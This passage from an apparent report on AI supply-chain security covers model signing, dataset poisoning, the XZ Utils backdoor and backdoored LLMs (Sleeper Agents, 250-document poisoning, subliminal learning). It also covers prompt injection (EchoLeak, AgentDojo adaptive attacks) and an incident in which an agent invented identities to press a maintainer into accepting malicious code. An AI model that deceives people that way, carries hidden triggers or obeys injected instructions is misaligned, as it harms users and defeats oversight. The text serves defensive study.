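1. *Find out who should have signed.* IBM's page gives the identity as granite.preview@ibm.com. The firm should take this from IBM and not from the download page, which an attacker could also have changed.
2. *Download everything.* Model sites often store large files separately and leave short pointers in their place. The hashes won't match until the download tool has fetched the real files.
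3. *Run the verifier* with the signature file, the expected identity and the identity provider, meaning the service that handled the signer's login.
4. *Let the tool compare.* It checks that the certificate belongs to that identity, that the signature fits the manifest and that each file on disk has the listed hash. A missing, changed or extra file makes the check fail.
5. *Load the copy that passed.* If the accounts software later fetches the model again by name, it may get different files, and the check no longer applies to them.

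A hurried user can go wrong at the third step. Anyone can get a valid Sigstore signature for any model, so a valid signature means little until the user has specified whose it should be. For this reason, the example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* include the claimed identity and the login provider. IBM's command also sets the tool to ignore the folder that holds the download's version history. That is reasonable, but the signature doesn't protect ignored paths, so the list of them should stay short.

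A valid signature shows who approved the files, but not whether the model sorts receipts well or had clean training data. For the same reason, users still need to scan signed models for malicious code. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the standard, raises the question of whether these scans are needed, and it has a commercial interest in the answer being yes.

### Bills of materials, and how much publishers disclose

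A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For an AI model, it can include the base model, training datasets, software libraries and licences. RAND's *Data Provenance* includes one such format, CycloneDX's machine-learning bill of materials, among the available tools. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, on the signing project's issue tracker, the developer ralphbean writes that the model signature helps verify integrity and authenticity, SLSA provenance describes how the model was built, and the bill of materials inventories its components. All three can use the same signed wrapper, with the item's hash in one part and the statement about it in the other.

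The inventory is most useful after something goes wrong. If researchers find that a dataset contained planted text, a firm with good inventories can search for the dataset's name and list every model that used it, much as an intelligence analyst could find every product that cited a withdrawn tender. Inventories become more necessary as developers build models from other models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, go to models derived from others in two or more rounds. But a publisher can leave a dataset out of a signed bill of materials, and checking hashes won't reveal the omission.

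Public models often lack even an informal version of this information. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which 14% disclosed their training datasets, 18% gave information on bias and 32% specified a licence. These figures count every model equally, regardless of how many people use it. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites research that scored documentation from 0 to 5 and found higher scores among the 1,000 most downloaded models than among the 1,000 least downloaded. The typical download therefore probably has better documentation than the typical model, though that documentation may still omit the training data.

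*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million Hugging Face models, found that only 6.6% of the models released with weights used safetensors, a format that stores numbers without executable code. The older pickle format can run a program as soon as someone loads the file. The share is surprisingly low for a format that has been the site's default since 2023. The figure counts every model equally.

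These figures cover documentation and formats, and don't measure how many models are signed. Most of the information about signing comes from the publishers themselves. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and HiddenLayer says Google's Kaggle is also adopting the standard. Buyers can reasonably insist on a signature when they use one of these catalogues, but a model chosen from Hugging Face may not have one.

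### Datasets that changed after curation

For years, some of the largest datasets were vulnerable because they did not contain their own data. LAION-400M, for example, was a list of about 400 million web addresses for images, with captions. The curators looked at the images once, but everyone who later trained a model had to download them again from the same addresses, where the content could have changed.

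*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how to exploit the interval. Some of the web domains on such lists had expired, so anyone could buy them and serve different images at the old addresses, while the list and its captions stayed unchanged. Carlini and colleagues called this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the later user see different content. They calculated that in 2022 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60.

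The remedy, which is the second step of the shared mechanism, is for the curator to publish a hash of each image beside its address, so that the downloader can discard any image that no longer matches its hash. Carlini and colleagues recommended this, and the maintainers of several datasets, including LAION-400M, then released SHA-256 hashes. A widely used download tool also gained an option to check them.

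Hashes solved only part of the problem. A website that shrinks its pictures to save space changes their hashes, so a downloader that rejects every mismatch loses good images along with bad ones, and anyone who wants the largest possible dataset is tempted to turn the check off. A hash taken at curation also protects whatever was there at the time, including any images that had already been tampered with.

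Carlini and colleagues' other attack exploits the periodic snapshots of Wikipedia that many developers use as training data. An attacker who can predict when the snapshot will reach an article can insert a falsehood just beforehand. Volunteers may remove it from the article within minutes, but it stays in the snapshot. They estimate that attackers could have altered about 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot this way if nothing else stopped them. Signing the snapshot wouldn't help, because the altered text was on Wikipedia when the snapshot was made. Saving articles in random order would make the timing harder to predict, and waiting before accepting recent edits would give volunteers time to remove falsehoods.

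The prices and percentages describe the web of 2022. Official guidance has since adopted the researchers' advice. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued *AI Data Security*, which covers data from collection to use in a running system. *AI Data Security* discusses both attacks and asks curators of web datasets to attach hashes to the raw data they list. It also advises organisations to track where data came from, verify hashes when they store or move it, and have each person who revises a trusted dataset sign the revision. It recommends signature methods that should withstand future quantum computers, which makes sense for records that may have to last for decades.

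The guidance is advisory. It covers supply-chain weaknesses, deliberate poisoning and data drift, which occurs when real-world conditions change and the data no longer reflects them. A fraud detector trained on genuine, signed invoices from 2023 may perform poorly on invoices from 2026, even though every hash still matches.

### When the record fails, and when it holds

A record fails if it is missing or if something in it is untrue. The remedies differ a good deal from case to case.

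| What happened | What the checks find | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher never made a record | Nothing to check | A rule for unsigned items |
| A platform or an attacker stripped it | The same as no record | A stored copy, found through a watermark |
| A thief took the signing key or account | Everything passes | Revocation that receivers check; a log that the owner watches |
| A stranger took over an old account name | The name matches | Checking the signer, or the hash of a version already tested |
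| A device signed material it did not capture | Everything passes until revocation | Repairing the device and revoking its certificate |

A reused name is the easiest of these to overlook because it requires no break-in. A model's address on Hugging Face combines an account name and a model name. If the owner deletes the account, someone else may be able to register its name and upload a different model at the same address. In 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, did this with abandoned names and found that major cloud services still offered models from those addresses. A firm that had written the address into its software would have fetched the new owner's files without warning. If the firm had checked the files against a recorded hash of the version it tested, they would have failed immediately.

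A record can also mislead when every line of it is true. For example, a certified camera can photograph a high-quality screen. The camera did take that picture at the recorded time and place, and its signature is valid, but the scene on the screen may never have happened. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* addresses this by checking whether the subject was three-dimensional, though as of December 2026 the feature is limited to still images. The check catches a flat screen but would not catch a staged scene, such as a false closure notice taped to the supplier's gates.

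Better signatures don't help in that case, because the signature has already done everything it can. Nor do they help with a poisoned Wikipedia snapshot or with XZ Utils, a compression tool that a trusted maintainer released in 2024 with a hidden way in for attackers. The policy accepted a signer who was the source of the problem.

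## Genuine models and code that are still harmful

The XZ Utils backdoor challenges the principle's third premise, that origin and handling predict safety well enough to act on, because the project's own maintainer added the harmful code. Most Linux systems include XZ Utils, a free set of compression programs. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did ordinary, useful work on it for more than two years. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), an analysis of the attack, traces how Tan set up the project's home on the code-hosting site GitHub, became its main contributor, took over as maintainer and began announcing releases. The first change for the backdoor dates from 22 January 2024, and the two affected versions, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, came out on 24 February and 9 March. Only eight recorded changes contained malicious code, and most of the rest looked like normal development.

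*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that Tan hid the code in files disguised as test data, and that altered build scripts unpacked it when somebody compiled XZ Utils. The code targeted the program that handles remote logins, so that an attacker could run commands on a machine without logging in. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ Utils. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) gives the flaw's severity score as 10.0, the highest possible.

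A signature check would have accepted both versions, because the project recognised Tan as a maintainer, Tan signed the releases, and nobody had changed the files since. A build record could have helped a little more. One altered script was in the release archive but not in the public source code, so a build service working only from the public code would have left it out. To include it, Tan would have had to publish it where other developers could read it, though they had already failed to notice the test files.

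Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while measuring the speed of other software. Remote logins on his test machine took about half a second too long and used far too much processing power, and he traced the delay to XZ Utils. The backdoor had also caused problems on 4 March with Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory faults. Freund made his findings public on 29 March. Both clues came from how the program behaved rather than from its provenance.

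The third premise would be false only if established maintainers released harmful code about as often as strangers do, and one case doesn't show that. But the case does show why a good record is weaker evidence than it seems. A patient attacker sends in the same useful changes as an honest volunteer, so those changes have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for telling the two apart. The long wait means the attack takes more time and resources, but it also makes success more damaging, because thousands of projects rely on the same few maintainers. In terms of the cost inequality, *p* is small and *L* is very large, while a signature check has a *d* of zero against this attack.

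AI agents could make the social side of such an attack easier. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 that offered malicious code to a real open-source project during a test of hacking skills in July. The agent invented identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. One of these accounts claimed to have reviewed it independently, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The maintainer refused the code after a warning from a student, who later confirmed his suspicion by running it in isolation. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, but it had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so the incident is poor evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. It does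 suggest that a project requiring two approvals needs to check that they came from two different people.

### How few documents can change a model

A company that signs a model is in effect also vouching for training text written by millions of strangers. Before 2025, researchers who studied poisoned training data usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it. Under that assumption, large models look safer because 0.1% of an enormous dataset is more text than most attackers could plant.

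Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training models from scratch. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The team trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. They trained each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents three times, for a total of 72 models.

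The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a chosen trigger phrase appeared, and to write normally otherwise. The team measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 or 500 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack still worked on it. A possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution.

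Smaller experiments gave similar results. Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They also fine-tuned two finished models (trained them further on a small, specialised dataset) to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In the fine-tuning experiments, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

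A curator is unlikely to find 250 poisoned documents by sampling. If the largest model's training set had 200 million documents and somebody read 10,000 of them at random, the chance of seeing any of the 250 would be about 1.2%. A record that establishes the origin of 99.99% of the dataset is not enough either, because the remaining 0.01% would be 20,000 documents. The origin of each document matters, and the attack on Wikipedia snapshots that Carlini and colleagues described would have supplied far more than 250 poisoned documents, each with a genuine Wikipedia address.

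Anthropic limits the result to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Producing gibberish is easy to learn and measure, but an attacker who wanted an agent to misdirect payments in particular circumstances might need many more examples. The largest model tested was also small by current standards. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The team did not test whether any backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant.

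### Backdoors after safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether standard safety training removes backdoors from a model. The team built models with backdoors, including one that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training often left the behaviour in place. Training against examples of the bad behaviour sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it passed more tests while the backdoor remained.

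The models were from an earlier generation, and the experiment started with the backdoor already working. Souly and colleagues note that Hubinger's team found that backdoors persisted more in larger models, but did not plant them during pretraining. They also cite an experiment in which gibberish backdoors planted during pretraining did survive. Those models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on less data than usual for their size. It is therefore still unknown whether 250 web pages could leave a lasting backdoor in a finished commercial model.

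Researchers have had some success in detecting backdoors by looking inside the model. Later in 2024, an Anthropic team trained a simple classifier on the sleeper-agent models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a prompt. The classifier distinguished prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from those that would not, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. However, Anthropic had built these backdoors itself, and the method may work less well on one that somebody else designed, especially if that person trained the model to evade such classifiers.

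### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Inspecting training text is even harder if the harmful part isn't in the text's meaning. Distillation is the common practice of training one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher). In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that the student picks up the teacher's preferences from data that has no visible connection with them, an effect they called subliminal learning.

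van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment at the University of Zurich and set out its steps:

1. Give a model a standing instruction to love owls, say, and to think about them all the time. This is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, and collect 30,000 answers.
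3. Discard anything that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Train a fresh copy of the original model on those lists, without the instruction about owls. This is the student.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

To check whether training on numbers alone changes a model's favourite animal, the experiment trains a second student on lists that the same original model wrote without any instruction about animals. If only the owl teacher's student names owls more often, the preference must have come from the owl teacher's lists. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the training data was program code or written reasoning, and when the trait was a general tendency to misbehave.

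The Zurich team confirmed the effect in two open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma3-4B, and then tried other traits. The effect was largest for preferences about politicians. Qwen named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers after training on the control lists and in about 78% after training on lists from a teacher with a preference for him. Preferences also passed on, though more weakly, when the teacher continued chess openings instead of number lists. But Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on lists from teachers that favoured them, and a third model, Ministral 8B, hardly changed.

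The lists contained only numbers, so a person reading them, or a filter searching them for animals, would find no sign of the teacher's preference. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the lists of a panda-favouring teacher from the control lists, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. More elaborate analysis may do better. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) mentions work by Hu and colleagues that recovered a teacher's trait from its data by optimising a prompt.

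### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. It nearly vanished when they trained Qwen on lists from OpenAI's GPT-4o. A short calculation, similar to an argument they gave, may explain why.

Suppose two models start with identical weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For a given prompt, let the matrix *J* describe how much each output moves when each weight moves. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ. One small training step that pulls the student's output towards the teacher's, with squared error as the measure of distance, changes the student's weights by *η* *J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *η* is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

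Δ · (*η* *J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = *η* |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0.

The overlap can't be negative, so the step never moves the student against the teacher's change, even when the prompt is only a request for numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so this direction is no longer guaranteed. The calculation covers one small step and doesn't predict how strong a preference will become, so it is compatible with the weak and reversed results in Zurich.

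The Zurich teachers got their preferences from an instruction, which does not change their weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests an explanation for that case: an instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's activations, and training builds a similar vector into the student's weights. In these experiments the student learned the vector even when its answers showed no sign of the trait. A tester who only asked the student questions could therefore miss the change.

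Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is a dependable way to pass on behaviour. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed to fine-tune a model by freezing the original weights, training two thin matrices and adding their product to those weights. The user chooses the matrices' width, called the rank. With Qwen, the effect was strongest at middling ranks and weak at very low and high ones, and it disappeared when the team trained all the weights. It also depended on whether the test used Qwen's default instructions, as the training had. Before training, Qwen named wolves in 8.9% of answers. After training at rank 32 on a wolf-loving teacher's lists, it named them in 50.4% of answers with the default instructions but only 12.9% without them.

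The Zurich replication used LoRA at rank 8, so it confirms the effect but does not answer this objection. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the objection may or may not apply to Cloud and colleagues' results with GPT models. Even if the effect is confined to LoRA, it matters to the many developers who choose LoRA for its low cost. The objection does weaken the idea that an attacker could count on the effect.

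### When the models are unrelated

A related effect does cross from one model family to another. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) replaced the number lists with short answers to ordinary requests, written by a teacher model with a hidden liking for a person, country or religion. They removed every answer in which a filter could detect the liking, but a range of other companies' models still acquired it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes transfer as most consistent between models of the same origin, but possible between others when the requests cover a broad range of subjects.

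None of the eleven defences that Draganov and colleagues applied to the data reliably stopped the effect. In one test, they trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers that Google's Gemma-3 had written with a hidden preference for the United Kingdom. GPT-4.1 then named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 50% of answers when the team had removed a random tenth of the data. The figure was 56% when a filtering model, which had been told exactly what the team had done, removed the data it flagged as suspicious, and 44% when another model reworded every answer. Rewording worked much better in another case, where it cut a smaller GPT model's preference for Ronald Reagan from 78% to 24%.

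Since the teacher and student started from different weights, something in the wording probably carried the preference. One answer the filter caught listed "bin liners" among things people forget to buy for a party, where an American would write "trash bags". Many fainter associations like this could remain after filtering. Draganov and colleagues suggest this explanation but have not identified the features responsible.

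In the main experiments, a teacher with the hidden preference produced all of the training data. When the team mixed in clean answers, the effect depended on the proportion of affected answers rather than their number. 2,000 affected answers among 5,000 had as much effect as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for triggers. A developer who blends data from several sources may therefore dilute a teacher's general preference without diluting a backdoor that somebody has planted in a few hundred documents.

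### What a dataset's record has to include

These experiments give a reason to record which model wrote each part of a dataset. If the accounts firm's receipt sorter was trained on 10,000 machine-written examples, inspecting them won't reliably reveal what else the sorter may have learned, so the record may be the only warning. Knowing the base versions of both the sorter and the model that wrote the examples also helps in judging the risk, since the original effect was strongest between related models.

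A provenance record needs to include the model's instructions and any fine-tuning as well as its name, much like an analyst's citation of an AI tool under ICS 206-01. In the Zurich experiment, Qwen2.5-7B wrote both the teacher's lists and the control lists, and only the teacher's standing instruction differed. A signed statement naming the model would have been true of both sets. As with a bill of materials, a seller with something to hide could leave the instruction out.

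### What provenance still does after it fails

A defender of the principle can reply that a record is useful even when it has let something harmful through. Once Freund had raised the alarm, system administrators needed only a version number to know whether they had the backdoor. *Wolves in the Repository* dates Debian's return to an older version to 28 March, 33 days after the first affected release. Suppose a harmful item does damage at a steady rate *r* for as long as it is in use. The loss is then

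*L* = *r* × (time to notice + time to find and remove every copy).

A good record helps a firm find and remove copies faster but does little to help it notice the problem sooner. If a firm takes three weeks to work out which of its systems used a bad dataset, and could have done so in an hour with an inventory, the inventory would have prevented about three weeks of damage.

The record also helps to assign blame, within limits. Developers used it to find and re-examine everything else Tan had contributed, but nobody has publicly established who Tan was. The prospect of blame is a stronger deterrent for a company with a reputation to lose.

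Recalling a model takes longer than recalling a program. Debian could replace one version of XZ Utils with another, but a developer can't remove the influence of 250 documents from a model's weights. The reliable remedy is to return to a copy saved before the bad data entered training and retrain from there without it. The developer must have kept that copy and must know when each document entered the training run. Every model that others have built from the affected one, or trained on its output, may also need to be rolled back and retrained.

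### Checks on the code and the model

Reproducible builds can reveal some software tampering that signatures miss. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file. Several people can compile the program separately and compare hashes, and a mismatch shows that somebody tampered with one of the builds. This would probably have exposed the tampering at SolarWinds. With XZ Utils, everyone who compiled the release archive might have got the same backdoored file. To find the backdoor, they would also have had to compare the archive with the public source code.

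Genuine code can still be harmful, so somebody has to read the source and run the program in isolation. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes that several people review each component and that testers watch what it does while they build and run it. Either measure might have caught the XZ backdoor, which ordinary malware scanners were unlikely to notice because of its design.

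Reproducing a large model is rarely practical. The training run may cost millions, and even an honest second run may not give the same hash, because the order in which thousands of processors add up their results can slightly change the final weights. Buyers have to rely more on behavioural tests, in which they give the model many prompts and examine the answers. Draganov and colleagues asked their altered models directly what they liked. A judging model found something odd in 100% of the tests of models whose preference needed no trigger, compared with 30% for an unaltered model. An automated auditing tool hardly distinguished these altered models from the unaltered one. Direct questioning did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

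Trying more prompts is not a good way around that difficulty. If the trigger is any sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities. Draganov and colleagues therefore recommend combining provenance with audits of the data and the trained model, and see promise in comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The accounts firm could make this comparison with a receipt sorter it had downloaded and fine-tuned itself. If it rents a model over the internet, it can send prompts and read the answers, but only the provider can inspect the weights.

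## Authority: which inputs may direct an AI agent

An AI agent that handles a firm's accounts can run on an untampered, correctly signed model and still pay a thief if it follows instructions in the wrong email. Believing an email and obeying it are separate decisions. A second independent report is further evidence, so it can make the agent more confident that a supplier has failed. Permission doesn't accumulate in this way, so an agent told to pay a bill by twenty honest strangers has no more right to move the firm's money than if only one had told it to.

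A single message can require an agent to decide both what to believe and whose instructions to follow. Suppose the firm's owner tells the agent to pay the supplier's latest invoice. The agent searches the inbox and finds the invoice for €18,400. It also finds an email in the supplier's name that gives a new bank account number and asks the agent to pay today and reply with a copy of the firm's supplier list. The account number is a claim, which the agent could reasonably believe after checking it. The two requests are instructions from someone with no authority over the firm. The claim is as dangerous as the instructions, because an agent that ignores the instructions but believes a false account number will still pay the thief.

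### Labelling the invoice

Information-flow control handles this with labels, which are tags recording where each piece of data came from or how far to trust it. Ordinary software keeps the labels outside the model. The simplest scheme has two integrity labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) writes their order as T ⊑ U. The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the less trusted of the two, and the software computes the label of any result from its inputs:

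*label(result) = label(input 1) ⊔ label(input 2) ⊔ …*

One untrusted input is enough to make the result untrusted, much as in Biba's low-water-mark policy. The firm's data would have these labels:

| Item | Where it came from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Request to pay the latest invoice | The owner, through the firm's own login | Trusted |
| Account number on file | The firm's supplier records | Trusted |
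| Purchase order for €18,400 | The firm's own records | Trusted |
| Supplier list | The firm's own records | Trusted, and confidential |
| Amount on the invoice | An email from outside | Untrusted |
| New account number and the orders beside it | An email from outside | Untrusted |

The owner then sets a policy. Only trusted inputs may cause the agent to make a payment or send a file. The amount may come from an invoice if it doesn't exceed the purchase order. The recipient must come from a trusted source, and if it doesn't, the software asks the owner. Confidential records may go only to addresses the owner has supplied. The agent might propose three calls:

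| Proposed call | What prompted it | Recipient | Amount or content | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay €18,400 to the account on file | Trusted | Trusted | Untrusted, within the purchase order | Permits |
| Pay €18,400 to the new account | Trusted | Untrusted | Untrusted, within the purchase order | Asks the owner |
| Email the supplier list to the sender | Untrusted | Untrusted | Confidential | Blocks |

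The policy must check each argument separately. The join of the labels in the first call is untrusted because the amount came from the invoice, so a policy that checked only the label of the whole call would block every invoice the firm received. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same example and also allows the amount to come from the invoice but requires the recipient to come from the user.

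If the owner calls the supplier's known number and confirms the new account, the software can relabel the account as trusted. Security engineers call this endorsement. It is only as reliable as the check behind it, and an owner who gets forty confirmation requests a day will soon approve them without calling anyone.

The tables also depend on the software being able to trace what prompted each call. If the model reads the thief's email in the same sequence as the owner's request, anything it does next may depend on the email. Its next decision is then labeled untrusted, and the policy has to stop all three calls, including the correct one. Untrusted labels spread quickly. If one message in 20 is untrusted, an agent that reads 50 messages has about a 92% chance of reading at least one untrusted message. ODNI's default classification for AI outputs also spreads markings because an output may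 depend on anything the model has read.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's email and documents. An outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search could place that email beside internal documents in the model's input. The instructions led the model to put internal information into a web address in its answer. The employee's software then loaded the address automatically, without a click, which sent the information to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

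The attack needed untrusted text and confidential data in the same context, and a way to send the data out. Confidentiality labels track the confidential data. Each label can list who may read an item, and when two items are combined, the join of their labels lists only the people on both. If the owner and the bookkeeper may read the supplier list but only the owner may read the payroll, only the owner may read a summary of the two. Copilot's answer would have been labelled both untrusted and confidential. A rule that blocked such an answer from triggering requests to outside addresses would have stopped the leak however the attacker worded the email. But a designer would have had to realise that displaying an answer can send data, because a policy that covered only the tools for sending email would not have stopped the leak.

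### AgentDojo, and attackers who adapt

Many tests of these defences use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks with simulated tools, such as those of a bank or a travel site. AgentDojo plants malicious prompts in data the agent may retrieve, such as an email from an unknown sender (*PromptArmor*, 2025). It scores the user's task and the attacker's separately by comparing the final state of the simulated world with the correct one. In *PromptArmor*'s evaluation, an undefended agent completed about 64% of users' tasks under attack and carried out the attacker's task about 55% of the time.

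AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed, while a real attacker can try again with different wording. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite injections repeatedly, knowing only whether each one worked. Five defences had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the rewritten attacks got past all of them except Progent, which limits the tool calls an agent may make. PIGuard, a classifier trained to spot injections, had blocked every fixed attack, but 28% of the rewritten ones succeeded. Ma and colleagues also cite work by Nasr and others in which attackers with access to the model's weights and full knowledge of the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against many published defences.

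A zero success rate for fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence works if it relies on recognising suspicious text. It is better evidence for a defence that blocks the action whatever the text contains, because rewording the attack doesn't change the account the money would go to.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to give some sources priority over others. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed ranking the developer's standing instructions first, the user's request second and tool output last. The model learns this ranking from examples in which the sources conflict. SecAlign, a related method from 2025, trains the model on pairs of answers to an input that contains an injected instruction, so that it prefers the answer that does the user's task.

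This training helps a good deal. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) reports that fixed attacks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model succeeded between 17% and 33% of the time on four test sets without a defence, and between 0% and 7% with SecAlign. In AgentDojo, Yan and colleagues found that 3.5% of attacks succeeded with SecAlign and that the agent completed 83% of tasks under attack. Neither comparison let the attacker adapt to SecAlign.

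It is less clear how much training-based defences reduce task completion. *PromptArmor* left out defences such as SecAlign because the training had made models worse at following instructions, so they did poorly on AgentDojo even without attacks. In the later test by Yan and colleagues, a model with SecAlign completed 89% of tasks when there were no attacks, more than with any other defence they tried. The underlying model may account for much of the difference.

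A ranking of instructions also applies only to instructions. A well-trained model might ignore the order to send the supplier list and still pay the new account, because it treats the account number as a fact about the supplier. The model has only learned a tendency to follow the ranking, so the firm can't be sure it will do so with the next email.

### CaMeL: a plan the email cannot change

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. It builds on Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern of 2023, in which one model plans and another reads outside material. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes how the parts fit together:

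1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a value from an email, a quarantined model with no tools extracts it, and the interpreter stores the value in a variable.
4. The interpreter tags each variable with its sources and with the people who may read it.
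5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that checks those tags.

The program might find the supplier's latest invoice, extract the amount, look up the account on file and make the payment. The planning model never reads the thief's email, so the email can't add a step that sends out the supplier list. But if the thief can get text into the document that the quarantined model reads, he might still change a value, for example by making the model return €81,400 instead of €18,400. The tag would correctly show that the amount came from an email, so a policy would have to compare the amount with the purchase order to catch the change.

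*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure in AgentDojo than three simpler defences: removing tools the task doesn't need, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after it. The drop in completed tasks was comparatively modest, and the paper predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The paper also applies CaMeL to groups of agents. If an attacker plants an injection in a database, one agent may pass it to another as part of a report, so each agent has to treat what it receives as untrusted.

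CaMeL was also significantly slower than several lighter defences when *ToolFence* (2026) tested them all in the same AgentDojo set-up, since it has to write a program and pass much of what the tools return through a second model. Those tests used existing attacks. An attacker who adapts has fewer options against CaMeL than against a filter, because his text cannot reach the planner, but he can still try different ways of altering a value.

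### FIDES: hiding data only when it would spoil the context

Microsoft's FIDES lets the agent decide its next step after each tool result, as most agents do, while trying to stop labels from spreading. It labels every message, tool call and result for both integrity and confidentiality (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). If showing a result to the planning model would lower the label of the model's whole context, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents, so the agent can send the invoice amount to the payment tool and keep its context trusted for the next decision.

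When the planning model needs to know something about the hidden text, it can ask a quarantined model, and the software restricts the answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no. An email can make the answer wrong, but a yes or no can't contain an instruction to send out the supplier list. FIDES records the type of each answer beside its label, and a policy can treat a yes or no as trusted while keeping free text untrusted. The attacker's influence grows with the number of permitted answers. If the answer can be any of 50 account numbers, for example, he could pick whichever one he wants.

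Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark, where it stopped every attack when given suitable policies. Without policy checks, every design they tried, including FIDES, let practical attacks through, so hiding text in variables didn't provide enough protection by itself. Under the same policies, FIDES completed an average of 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length. The result with o1 came close to that of a person making the best choices within the same limits. With the policies off, FIDES's extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3% compared with the basic agent.

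The attacks came from the AgentDojo benchmark itself, but FIDES does not need to recognise an attack to block it. Its protection depends on accurate labels and suitable policies, which are harder to ensure outside a benchmark. The experimenters knew AgentDojo's tools and tasks, while a firm has to write policies for requests its staff haven't anticipated.

### When outside text has to decide

An agent can't always keep outside text from affecting what it does. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls works whatever the data contains. Paying an invoice to the account on file is such a task if the agent passes the amount as a variable. Their example of a data-dependent task is a request to complete the items due today on a to-do list. The list determines which tools the agent needs, so a planner that never reads it can't complete the request.

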